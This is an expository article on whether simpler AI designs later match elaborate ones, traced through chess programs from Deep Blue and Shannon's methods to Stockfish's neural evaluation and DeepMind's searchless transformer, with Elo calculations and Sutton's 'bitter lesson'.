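# Whether simpler algorithms later match complicated state-of-the-art AI designs

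## What counts as simpler, and what counts as a match

In artificial intelligence research, the first system to reach a new level of ability often has many parts that people designed by hand for a single task. In some fields, a simpler system has later reached the same level. How regularly this happens, and how fully the later system matches the first, affects how much anyone can infer about future AI designs from today's. The answers depend on what "simpler" and "match" mean, and people use both words loosely.

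Chess programs show how hard it can be to judge whether a design has become simpler. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored positions on some 8,000 features wired into custom chips. *Deep Blue*, a 2001 paper by its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, lists "a complex evaluation function" among the reasons it won. Stockfish, the free program that now leads the field, contains no hand-written scoring rules. Its developers deleted the last of them in version 16.1 and left the scoring to neural networks. The Stockfish project reported a gain of up to 27 rating points over the previous version, but the same release brought a new network design, so the gain does not measure the effect of the deletion alone. The program got no weaker without the rules, but it is harder to say whether it got simpler. The project says it used hundreds of billions of training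 positions for version 19, all scored by a network from a different chess program.

### Search, evaluation and learning

Most of the vocabulary goes back to Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Search means examining possible future moves before choosing one. An evaluation function scores a position without looking further ahead. Shannon's sample function gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available, then subtracts the opponent's total, worked out the same way. Shannon called the half-point and tenth-point weights rough estimates.

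Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The program evaluates the nine resulting positions and assumes that Black will pick the reply that is worst for White. In Shannon's example, those replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move that leads to +1. A deeper search repeats this process over more moves, choosing the best option for White on White's turns and the worst for White on Black's.

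A neural network can take over the evaluation. It is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes gradually until the outputs fit a set of examples. People choose the network's general form but don't specify how much an isolated pawn weakens a position. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the results of its own actions instead of from worked examples. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, learns only from games against itself. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes how its network takes a board position as input and produces an estimate of who will win and a set of preferences among the moves, which together guide a search through future positions. This makes it both a value network, which estimates who will win, and a policy network, which proposes moves.

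In an ablation, researchers remove part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. It rated 2858 in their tournament with search and 2418 with its value network alone. An ablation like this measures how much a finished system depends on a part, but it doesn't show whether a different system, built without that part from the start, would lose as much.

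Distillation means training one system to imitate the outputs of another. An image classifier that labels a picture "dog" also assigns probabilities to the other possible labels. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, these probabilities hold more information than the label alone, and a smaller network can learn to reproduce them all. Ruoss and colleagues did something similar with two quite different kinds of program. They had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in a large collection of positions, then trained a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) to predict those estimates. The transformer plays the move with the best prediction, without doing any search of its own. It approximates Stockfish well but imperfectly.

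### Five senses of "simpler"

People who call one system simpler than another may have any of these in mind:

- A shorter program: it takes less text to write the method down.
- Fewer hand-designed parts, meaning components, rules or input features that people wrote for the task. The count can be awkward. In version 19 the Stockfish developers retired one of the program's two networks and removed some redundant input features, and they also added new features that describe pairs of pawns.
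- Less task knowledge, by whatever route the knowledge gets in.
- Less training compute, the calculation spent once, on building the system.
- Less run-time compute, the calculation spent every time someone uses it.

A design can have hand-designed parts without task knowledge, or the reverse, though the two are easy to confuse. People designed AlphaZero's tree search, but it contains no chess knowledge. The searchless transformer contains no rules for scoring chess positions, yet it absorbed plenty of human chess knowledge indirectly. Its training values came from Stockfish 16, and Ruoss and colleagues note that Stockfish 16's own network learned from an earlier Stockfish that used human chess heuristics.

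Compute used in training and compute used when a system runs can partly substitute for each other. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained AlphaZero-style players for Hex, a game in which each side tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. He found that more training could replace some search during play, and vice versa, according to a simple relationship. It was surprising that the two could be exchanged so easily, because search during play had seemed to need much less compute. Jones suggests this is because search has to do well on only one position, while training has to improve the player across all the positions it might meet. So a system that uses little compute when it runs may have used more in training.

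A program can be simple to describe and still take far too long to run. The clearest example is Shannon's method for playing perfect chess, which lists every move from the current position, every reply and so on to the end of every possible game, then works backward to find the best first move. The program would be short and would need only the rules of chess, with no evaluation function or training. But with about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and 40 such pairs give 10^120 lines of play. Shannon wrote that at one line per microsecond, the first move would take over 10^90 years, though his own figures give about 10^106.

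He also considered a dictionary listing the right move for every position. That program is even shorter and only has to look up moves during a game, but somebody would have to fill in around 10^43 entries. His rough evaluation function is more complicated than these programs because it adds rules, exceptions and guessed weights. It also gives up perfect play, but it lets the program finish its calculation.

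For some tasks, a method can be simple in nearly every sense. Shannon gives the known rule for perfect play in Nim, a game where players take matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move has a lost position. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 become 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so whoever must move loses against correct play. The rule is short, needs no training and runs instantly, but it consists entirely of knowledge about Nim and is useless for anything else.

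### Capability matches and frontier matches

Suppose an elaborate chess program is rated 2500 when it is released. Five years later, a simpler program reaches 2500, but the best program in the world is now rated 2750. The simpler program has achieved a capability match because it has reached the elaborate program's original level. It is still 250 points short of a frontier match, which would require equaling the best system of its own day.

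The Elo scale, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, turns such a gap into a prediction. The formula, which Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, set out for American tournament play, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. For the stronger program in the example, d is 250, and 250/400 is 0.625. Ten to the power −0.625 is about 0.237, and 1/1.237 is about 0.81. The frontier program should take some 81 points from every 100 games. That might mean 81 wins and 19 losses, or 62 wins, 38 draws and no losses at all; the formula does not distinguish between them.

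The 400 in the Elo formula is a convention. American players already treated 200 points as the width of a class, and Elo wanted a player one class above an opponent to score about 75 percent. An exponent of −0.477 would give 75 percent. The notes to the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) show that rounding it to −0.5 gives 76 percent, which is close enough, and a 200-point gap then requires a divisor of 400.

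The formula can also be used to calculate a rating difference from results. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 very fast games between a version with the program's first neural evaluation and the version with hand-written evaluation. The neural version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. That is a score of 63 percent, and solving for d gives about 93 points.

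A chess rating is meaningful only within the group of players it was earned against. On the chess site Lichess, the searchless transformer of Ruoss and colleagues earned a rating of 2895 against humans at blitz, a fast form of the game. The same network earned 2299 against other programs. A claim that a plain system has "reached 2900" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which opponents it played.

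The choice of test matters as much. On a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, the transformer solved 95.4 percent and AlphaZero, with search, solved 95.6 percent. But in the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, AlphaZero rated 171 Elo points higher, enough for an expected score of about 73 percent. When two systems solve nearly every problem in a test, their scores can barely differ, even if one system is much stronger. Most fields outside games have only tests of this kind, with a maximum score and no opponents. In the same tournament, Stockfish, given a second and a half per position, rated 2935 to the transformer's 2299, a gap that predicts it would take more than 97 points in 100. The transformer's grandmaster-level rating against humans is evidence that it matches older search programs, though only at blitz, but it is far from matching the frontier.

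The frontier also moves while the simpler system is catching up. The Stockfish project claimed up to 46 points for version 18 over version 17, and up to 44 more for version 19. A design that drew level with version 17 and then stopped improving would have matched the frontier only until version 18 came out.

### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

The best-known argument in this area is *The Bitter Lesson*, a March 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) claims that over seventy years of AI research "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His argument rests on the falling price of computation. Available computing power hardly changes during a typical research project, so the obvious way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the task. This helps at once and satisfies the researcher. Over a somewhat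 longer period, computing power grows enormously, the built-in knowledge stops helping and may get in the way, and a rival approach that can use the extra computation overtakes the system. Sutton names two kinds of method that can use more computation almost without limit, search and learning. He concludes that researchers should build in only the machinery for discovering things, not their own discoveries.

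Sutton's examples are computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods that did far more calculation beat entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Experiments on board games lend some support to the premise that more computation reliably improves performance. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* reports that in Hex, each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of Elo points to AlphaZero-style players, and that this number is the same across board sizes. But Hex is a small game with simple rules, and Sutton argues from historical cases he chose, without looking for fields in which built-in knowledge remained competitive. He says that vision researchers have discarded the old hand-designed features, but he allows that modern networks keep convolution (applying the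 same small filter at every place in an image) and "certain kinds of invariances", which people built in.

Sutton compares general methods with task-specific ones, and a general method need not be simple. It can be long, intricate and extremely expensive. He predicts that the winners will use more computation, so he expects later systems to be less simple in terms of training and run-time compute. The Nim rule, by contrast, is extremely simple but not general at all. Sutton calls the search that beat Kasparov in 1997 the "simpler" approach, special hardware included, but Campbell and colleagues write that they spent the vast majority of their time between their two matches with Kasparov designing, testing and tuning the evaluation function. Sutton means that the machine relied little on a human style of thought, while the builders were counting features. Both descriptions are fair, so a case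 that supports the bitter lesson may not show that anything got simpler.

### Questions for each case

To assess an apparent simplification, in chess or elsewhere, we need to know which part the later designers removed, such as a search, a set of scoring rules or a collection of human games. We also need to know what replaced it, which is often something that a diagram of the program leaves out, like a larger training run. The time the change took matters because a plainer design that arrives within a year has very different implications for a forecaster from one that arrives after twenty. It also matters whether the later system depended on the earlier one. The searchless transformer was trained on values from Stockfish, and Stockfish 19 was trained on scores from a Leela network, so neither shows that the plainer design could have come first. Finally, we need to know whether the later system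 matched the best systems of its time or only the level that the elaborate system had reached in its own day.

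## Chess programs that search: from Deep Blue to Stockfish 19

Deep Blue won its match in 1997 and Stockfish 19 came out in 2026, but they choose moves in broadly the same way. Each searches a tree of possible moves and scores the positions at the ends of the branches. Stockfish searches a much smaller part of the tree, and people no longer decide how much each feature of a position is worth.

### Alpha-beta search

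In Shannon's example, White picks the move that turns out best after Black has picked the worst reply. Programmers call this procedure minimax, and it needs a score for every position at the bottom of the tree. Alpha-beta search gets the same answer from fewer scores. Call White's three moves A, B and C, and suppose that Black's replies lead to these scores for White:

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Worst for White |
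|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | +6 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +3 | +5 | −7 |
| C | +2 | −6 | +8 | −6 |

Minimax and alpha-beta both choose A, but minimax scores all nine positions and alpha-beta scores only six. Alpha-beta starts with the three replies to A and finds that A is worth +1. The first reply to B scores −7. Black could choose that reply, so B is worth at most −7, and the program skips the other two replies. The first reply to C scores +2, which is better than +1, so the program scores the second reply. That one scores −6, so the program skips the third.

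During the search, the program passes two numbers down the tree. Alpha is the score that the side to move can already count on from moves examined earlier. Beta is the score that the opponent can already hold that side to. Once a position's score reaches beta, the program stops examining the position because the opponent would avoid it. This step takes one line in the code that Campbell and colleagues published for Deep Blue.

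How many positions the program can skip depends on the order in which it looks at moves. If it looks at B first, then C, then A, it has to score all nine positions. In the best order it scores five, three for A and one each for B and C. With 30 moves and 30 replies to each, the best case is 30 + 29 = 59 positions instead of 900. Deep Blue's chips therefore tried captures first, starting with low-valued pieces taking high-valued ones, and then tried the other moves according to how central they were.

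### Deep Blue's search

Deep Blue had 30 general-purpose processors, each controlling 16 custom chess chips, or 480 chips in all. One processor searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to the other 29, which searched a few moves further and passed their positions to the chips. In the middle of a game, a chip usually searched another four or five plies (a ply is one move by one side), followed captures and some checks beyond that, and scored the positions it reached.

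According to the paper Hsu wrote with Campbell and Hoane, Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second in the 1997 match, over all searches longer than a minute. It came close to 200 million in quiet positions and averaged about 100 million in tactical ones. The usual figure for its speed is 200 million, which Hsu gives as the average in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*. Together, the chips could have searched around a billion positions a second, but the processors couldn't keep them all busy.

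In three minutes, Deep Blue searched every line to an average depth of 12.2 plies, and it searched some lines much further. Its builders chose this uneven search after Deep Thought, one of their earlier machines, lost a correspondence game to Mike Valvo, who had clearly looked further ahead than the program. A machine that searches every line equally far can't reach the depth at which strong players calculate forced sequences.

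The program chose which lines to extend by giving credit for forcing moves, such as a move that was far better than every alternative or was the only legal one. It kept a separate balance of credit for each side, in quarters of a ply. When a balance went over 2, the program converted some of it into extra depth, adding one ply for a balance of 2.5 and two for a balance of 3.25. It also subtracted the same amount from the other side's balance, because otherwise both sides could keep earning credit and the search would never end. In a test on a single processor with its chips, the builders estimated that a search with a nominal depth of 12 plies followed some lines to about 40. These extensions reduced the depth of the rest of the search by roughly two plies.

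### Deep Blue's evaluation function

The version of Deep Blue that lost to Kasparov in 1996 recognized around 6,400 features of a position, and the 1997 version recognized over 8,000. The builders added some of the new features to address specific problems they had noticed in the 1996 match or in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

The table for rooks shows how detailed this was. For each file (a column of the board), the chip looked up a value that depended on five facts:

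- whether an enemy pawn stood on the file
- which of four kinds of obstacle or guard limited the rook there
- whether the rook's own side had a pawn on the file
- whether zero, one or two rooks counted as active there
- how close the file was to the center, in four grades

That makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations for each color. A special rule also gave a rook about half its open-file value if the pawn in front of it might be able to open the file by capturing an enemy pawn. Campbell and colleagues write that this rule was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

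People set most of these values by hand. When the team used an automatic method to check the weights for pawns sheltering a king, it found that the hand-set values were systematically too low. The team raised them before the match, and Campbell and colleagues report some evidence that play improved.

Deep Blue also drew on human chess for its openings. Benjamin and three other grandmasters helped compile about 4,000 opening positions. For openings outside that collection, the program used statistics from 700,000 grandmaster games and gave a bonus of up to half a pawn to moves that strong players had favored.

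Sutton can still call Deep Blue "simpler" because he is comparing it with programs that tried to copy human understanding of chess. Its builders were comparing it with their own earlier machines. Campbell and colleagues list the main differences:

| Machine | First played | Chess processors | Positions per second | Groups of evaluation features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2–6 | 0.7–2 million | 4 |
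| Deep Blue, first version | 1996 | 216 | 50–100 million | 32 |
| Deep Blue, second version | 1997 | 480 | 100–200 million | 38 |

By this comparison, the winning machine was both the most complicated and the fastest of the three. According to Hsu's slides, Deep Thought could play at grandmaster level in tournaments but not in matches, where a human opponent has time to study the machine's mistakes and exploit them. Hsu therefore treated chip speed as secondary and wanted the chip to contain every evaluation term from the chess books, plus terms for every known weakness of computer players.

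Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as a non-expert outsider, replied to Sutton that Deep Blue combined massive search with expert knowledge. That seems right, but the matches can't show how much each part contributed, because the number of chips more than doubled and the evaluation grew by about a quarter between the 1996 match and the better result in 1997. Nielsen also guesses, while saying he has no evidence, that a system like AlphaZero built on 1997 hardware would have lost badly to Deep Blue. If he is right, the complicated design was the best one available at the time, even though a more general method later overtook it.

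### Better software on old computers

Faster computers would eventually have made the special chips unnecessary. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) ran Stockfish 8, a 2016 program with no neural network, at the speeds of old machines to find out how much of the later progress came from software. He estimated that it would have played at Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz 486, an ordinary desktop processor from 1994.

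The estimated date when an ordinary home computer running Stockfish could have played at Kasparov's level depends on how one estimates the chess speed of old processors. Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) used measurements of Stockfish's speed on old machines instead of general processor ratings, which moved the date to 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory. The PC programs actually available didn't reach Kasparov's level until about 2006, so the better software was worth roughly ten years of hardware progress.

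Hippke measured the program's strength while repeatedly halving the number of positions it could search. At 17.5 million positions per move, it rated 3302. Four halvings from there lowered its rating by only 97 points, while four halvings from 68,000 positions to 4,300 lowered it by 899. Extra speed helps a slow program much more than a fast one, so no single conversion between software and hardware gains holds at every level.

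Kasparov's rating falls between Stockfish's results at 68,000 and 137,000 positions per move. At its average speed, Deep Blue searched about 23 billion positions in three minutes, over 150,000 times as many. That ratio is rough because the two programs count positions differently and Stockfish's rating came from games against other programs. Even if the rating list overrated Stockfish by 400 points, Stockfish would still have needed about 5,000 times fewer positions than Deep Blue.

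Much of the saving probably came from searching less of the tree. Deep Blue's builders wanted to examine every line to a reasonable minimum depth as insurance against simple mistakes, and they saw too little evidence for pruning, which means using rules of thumb to abandon unpromising lines early. Unlike alpha-beta, this kind of pruning can miss the right move. By 2001, Campbell and colleagues thought pruning might have improved Deep Blue significantly. If the saving did come from pruning, hand-designed search rules partly replaced the chips. The later system needed far simpler hardware, but its software wasn't necessarily simpler.

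The opposite experiment puts an old program on a new computer. Hippke first tried Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish, which made it impossible to measure the gap between them. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) therefore compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish in those years, but version 3 needed 32 times the computing power to match version 13.

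The eightfold speedup raised version 3's rating by 189 Elo points. On the CCRL list, which rates many programs against one another, versions 3 and 13 were 379 points apart, so hardware accounts for half the gap. In Stockfish's tests against its own older versions, the gap was 631 points, and hardware accounts for only 30 percent. Hippke concludes that software explains 50 to 70 percent of the progress. He tested only fast games, and the share could be different in slow ones. Version 13 also had a neural network, so his software share includes the results of computation done earlier, in training.

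### Programs of 4,096 bytes

If simpler means shorter, some of the simplest strong chess programs compete in a side event of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a competition between programs, where each entry must fit in 4,096 bytes. Chessdom's *Tiniest of engines produce a 3000 ELO+ show at TCEC 4k* reports that the best two, Ice4 and 4ku, have ratings of over 3,000. Ice4 later won the fourth of these events with 43.5 points from 48 games, and Chessdom's *Ice4 is the strongest 4k chess engine* gives its rating afterward as 3041.

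The tables of values for Deep Blue's evaluation were larger than these entire programs. The table sizes that Campbell and colleagues list work out to about 101,000 bits, or 12,700 bytes, not counting the circuits that recognized the features. The comparison makes the small programs look a little smaller than they are because they are compressed. kz04px, in *4ku*, describes a 3,937-byte file of compressed source code with the spaces and comments removed. When the file is run, a script unpacks the code and compiles it with a C++ compiler, which must already be on the computer and doesn't count toward the size limit.

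The limit doesn't cover hardware either. *Ice4* (Minus Kelvin, 2023) lists a version for the main TCEC competition that runs 101 threads and uses 96 GiB of memory to store results for possible reuse. The ordinary version runs one thread with 8 MB. A tiny program can still use a very large amount of compute when it runs, and its TCEC rating partly reflects that.

4ku's rating varies from list to list. Chessengeria's *4ku 2.0* puts that version at over 2,700, while Chessdom has 4ku above 3,000. The figures may refer to different versions, and they come from different opponents and computers, so they aren't directly comparable. The rules for ending a game can also affect a rating. Blass (2023), in *4ku 3.0*, describes a game in which 4ku had a king, queen and rook against a lone king, which a human beginner could easily win, but gave away the rook and drew. CCRL's testers award results before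 checkmate, so Blass suspects that CCRL's rating may include wins 4ku couldn't have finished.

Chess programs of 4,096 bytes probably match Deep Blue when run on modern hardware. Hippke gives Deep Blue a rating of 2900, but admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary because it rests on a close match with one human. The small programs' ratings of 3,000 in a pool of programs also suggest a match, but can't prove it. They are certainly far weaker than the best current programs. By May 2025, Chessdom's *surprising leader at tcec swiss 8 after four rounds* (2025) listed them at 3100 or more and Stockfish above 3700. With a gap of 600 points, Stockfish should score about 97 points in every 100 games.

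### How Stockfish dropped its handwritten rules

Stockfish gained a neural evaluation in version 12 but kept its handwritten one for another five releases. By July 2023, it used the handwritten evaluation only to score positions where one side had so much extra material that the game was nearly over. The handwritten evaluation was less accurate than the network, but in those positions its speed mattered more. It took up about a quarter of Stockfish's code. The developers had once thought this code might provide useful inputs for the network or the search, but it never did.

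Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces the developers' tests of the deletion. In 100,000 games against the version that still had the rules, the version without them won 24,916, lost 25,592 and drew 49,492. Its score was

(24,916 + 49,492 / 2) / 100,000 = 0.49662

The Elo formula, turned around to give a rating difference from a score, is

d = 400 × log₁₀(score / (1 − score))

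so here

d = 400 × log₁₀(0.49662 / 0.50338) = −2.35

The margin of error is ±1.1 points, so the drop in strength was real, but it amounts to 676 more losses than wins in 100,000 games. Two further runs of the same length gave −1.74 and −1.70. The developers expected the drop to shrink when the program had more time to think. By 2023 the networks handled nearly everything the rules had once handled. Like any ablation, the test measured only how much the finished program still depended on the rules.

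### The test for removing code

Stockfish's developers normally test simplifications with a stricter procedure, described in Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. The testers choose a lower and an upper value, in Elo points, for the change's possible effect on playing strength. As the games come in, they calculate how many times more probable the results would be if the upper value were true than if the lower one were. They stop when this ratio is high enough to accept the change or low enough to reject it.

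Stockfish's testers track the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio and stop a test when it reaches +2.94 or −2.94. They accept a 5 percent chance of error in each direction, so the ratio has to reach 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94. An obvious improvement or mistake takes relatively few games to settle, but a change that makes almost no difference can take hundreds of thousands.

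For a new idea, the two values are 0 and 2 in fast games, then 0.5 and 2.5 in slower ones. For a simplification, they are −1.75 and 0.25 in both. A change with no effect on strength will therefore usually fail if it adds code and pass if it removes code. The developers accept a small loss of strength in exchange for shorter code. A removal whose true value is −0.75, halfway between the bounds, has an even chance of passing each stage, so the tests can accept a series of small losses.

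The published results fit these bounds only on a normalized Elo scale, which divides the winning margin by the spread of the results. Stockfish's matches have many draws, so a normalized point is worth about half an ordinary one. The three runs without the handwritten rules scored −4.62, −3.72 and −3.95 on this scale, far below −1.75, so the deletion would almost certainly have failed the normal test for simplifications. The developers made it anyway because they no longer wanted to maintain a quarter of the program for two Elo points.

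A more typical case is a change by Shawn Xu called "Simplify SMP Reduction", which the project accepted in September 2025. Judging by the title, it simplified a rule for shortening parts of the search when Stockfish runs on several processor threads. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250902-1841* (2025) gives the results:

| Stage | Games | Wins | Losses | Draws | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
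| Fast games | 232,784 | 59,845 | 59,841 | 113,098 | 2.94 |
| Slower games | 374,270 | 95,978 | 96,113 | 182,179 | 2.95 |

The simpler version, which removed one small rule, passed both stages of testing after more than 600,000 games in total. It won four more games than it lost in the fast stage and lost 135 more than it won in the slower one. A deficit of 135 in 374,270 games is about −0.13 ordinary Elo points, or −0.27 on the normalized scale, which is much closer to the test's upper bound of 0.25 than to its lower bound of −1.75.

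### New hand-designed features

The handwritten rules had been useful for scoring lopsided positions quickly. When the developers deleted them, they suggested that a faster, less accurate network might do the same job. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the rules, included a second, smaller network for positions that are easily decided. The developers removed that network too in Stockfish 19, about three years after deleting the rules. The project says this made the program stronger in positions that the small network had handled poorly.

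In the meantime, the developers had made the main network's input more elaborate. This type of network receives a long list of yes-or-no facts about the position, and people decide which facts to include. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, added "threat inputs", which mark the pieces that are under threat. According to the project, they made the evaluation more accurate. Later the same year, Stockfish 19 dropped the threat inputs that had proved redundant, which made the program file smaller, and added the inputs for pairs of pawns.

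Deep Blue had features for threatened pieces too. One of its registers held a bonus for attacking a piece that the opponent couldn't safely leave where it was, and others covered pieces that were both threatened and pinned. Its builders had to choose the size of each bonus. Stockfish's developers choose only which facts about a position to give the network, and training determines what those facts are worth, alone and in combination. This removes a great deal of tuning, which Campbell and colleagues describe as a difficult task with 8,000 features. Developers still have to decide that threats and pawn structure deserve special treatment, and in 2026 giving them that treatment still gained rating points at the top level of computer chess.

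The amount of calculation hasn't fallen either. On the most powerful hardware, Stockfish 18 searches over 500 million positions a second, compared with a sustained maximum of 330 million for Deep Blue in 1997. These figures don't include the computation used to train Stockfish's network.

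## Chess without search: networks that choose a move directly

Stockfish's developers removed the handwritten evaluation but kept the search. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer to play without search by predicting Stockfish's results.

### How the network learned

Ruoss and colleagues used 10 million games that people had played on Lichess in February 2023 as a source of realistic positions, and ignored the moves the players had chosen. Removing duplicates left about 530 million positions. Stockfish 16 then spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of how good a move was. The team published the collection as ChessBench.

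Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The team converted them into chances of winning:

win percentage = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

A one-pawn lead becomes a 59 percent chance of winning, and a five-pawn lead becomes 86 percent. The network reads a position as a string of 77 characters, along with a code for one move, and outputs a probability for each of 128 equal bins between 0 and 100 percent. Training pushed those probabilities toward the bin that contained Stockfish's estimate. The largest version had 270 million parameters.

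During a game, the program does this for each legal move and picks the one with the highest expected value:

move played = argmax over legal moves a of Σ z × P(z | s, a)

Here s is the position, z is the win percentage that a bin stands for, and P(z | s, a) is the probability the network gives that bin for move a. The sum runs over all the bins, and "argmax" means the move with the largest sum. If the network gives a knight move a 70 percent chance of being worth 60 and a 30 percent chance of being worth 40, the move's expected value is 54, so the program prefers it to a bishop move with an expected value of 52.

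The team also trained small networks to score whole positions or to copy the move Stockfish chose. When all three kinds learned from the same games, the network that scored moves finished 235 Elo points above the one that scored positions and 492 above the one that copied Stockfish. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so the move-scoring network had about 30 times as much training data. With equal amounts of data, it was level with the position-scoring network. Most of its advantage over that network therefore came from the extra Stockfish scores it trained on.

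### The results

In the team's tournament, each pair of programs played 400 games. AlphaZero and Leela played in three ways: by taking the policy network's top-ranked move, by using the value network to score the position after each legal move, and by running a search of 400 simulations. Each simulation follows one line of moves and evaluates the position it reaches.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Rating against bots on Lichess | Puzzles solved (%) |
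|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind network, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 2054 | 88.9 |
| DeepMind network, 136 million | No | 2259 | 2156 | 94.5 |
| DeepMind network, 270 million | No | 2299 | 2299 | 95.4 |
| AlphaZero, policy network | No | 1777 | – | 56.1 |
| AlphaZero, value network | No | 1992 | – | 82.0 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | – | 95.6 |
| Leela, policy network | No | 2292 | 2224 | 88.6 |
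| Leela, value network | No | 2418 | 2318 | 95.9 |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 2620 | 99.6 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 2713 | 99.8 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | Yes | 2935 | 2940 | 100.0 |

The team set the tournament's separate rating scale by assigning the largest network 2299, its rating against bots on Lichess, so that network's tournament and Lichess ratings necessarily match.

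Stockfish, which labeled the training data using 50 milliseconds per legal move, finished 412 rating points above the largest network. That lead is enough to score about 91 out of 100 in a 100-game match. Ruoss and colleagues write that they don't know whether a larger network would close the gap.

Dropping the search didn't save much time. DeepMind's largest network took an average of 57 milliseconds to choose a move on one of Google's AI chips. Leela took 116 milliseconds with a search of 400 simulations and was rated 559 points higher. DeepMind's network is large and has to score every legal move, so choosing a move takes a lot of computation even without a search.

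The program also used Stockfish in positions it was already winning easily. In the training data, every forced checkmate counted as 100 percent, whether it took three moves or ten. The network therefore scored fast and slow wins alike, and it had no memory of its earlier moves, so it sometimes switched between plans and failed to win. To prevent this, when its five best moves all scored above 99 percent and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played whichever of them Stockfish ranked highest.

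### Why the rating was higher against humans

The largest network earned a blitz rating of 2895 against humans, almost 600 points more than against bots. One of three possible explanations Ruoss and colleagues offer is that humans often resign lost positions, so the network doesn't have to finish the game, while bots play on. Another is that humans and bots on Lichess rarely play each other, so the same rating may reflect different strengths in the two groups.

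The remaining explanation is that bots punish mistakes more reliably than humans do. Strong players who reviewed the games said the network played aggressively and often made sacrifices that set its opponent difficult problems. Some of the sacrifices were unsound. In most of its losses to bots, the network made a single tactical blunder and the bot found the refutation.

Human opponents are less likely to punish such blunders in blitz because they have only a few minutes for the whole game. In a slower game, the human would have time to look for the refutation, but the network would play exactly as before because it does a fixed amount of calculation per move. Its rating against humans would probably be lower at that pace, though nobody has published a test of this. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for this reason, noting that the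 evidence from games against humans for networks of this kind comes from online blitz, apart from a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. Online ratings also tend to be well above in-person ratings.

The rating against humans is based on 174 games and the rating against bots on 228. Those samples are too small to establish small differences in rating, but their size doesn't explain a 600-point gap.

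### Leela's networks

Leela Chess Zero's developers replied that their networks could already play this well without search. In *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network*, they tested their networks on difficult Lichess puzzles and called the latest ones "significantly stronger" than DeepMind's. DeepMind's own tournament supports the claim. Leela's policy network rated about the same as DeepMind's largest network, and Leela's value network rated 119 points higher. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that Leela's networks play better without search than theirs, and attribute this to chess-specific adaptations.

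Leela's older networks used convolution, in which each square receives information only from its neighbors. Information about a piece on h8 needs at least seven steps to reach a1, although a bishop can cross the board in one move. In a transformer, every square can receive information directly from every other square. The developers then added a component called smolgen, which adjusts the connections between squares to suit the position. In a blocked position, for example, distant squares should affect each other less.

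Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* gives the gain of each new network over the best convolutional one, without search:

| Network | Date | Main changes | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT1 | August 2022 | Transformer | 13 |
| BT2 | March 2023 | Smolgen, more attention heads | 123 |
| BT3 | October 2023 | Still more attention heads, new input layer | 179 |
| BT4 | February 2024 | Roughly double the size | 270 |

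Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that pass information between squares. Switching to a transformer by itself produced almost no gain. More than half of the total gain came from changes to the design, and the rest came with the increase in size. BT4 still needed less calculation per position than the convolutional network it replaced.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) compares a related network, Chessformer, with DeepMind's. On the scale where DeepMind's network is rated 2299, the 240-million-parameter Chessformer was rated 2347 when it played its first choice and 2385 when it scored every legal move. When playing its first choice, Chessformer needed about a thirtieth of the computation that DeepMind's network did.

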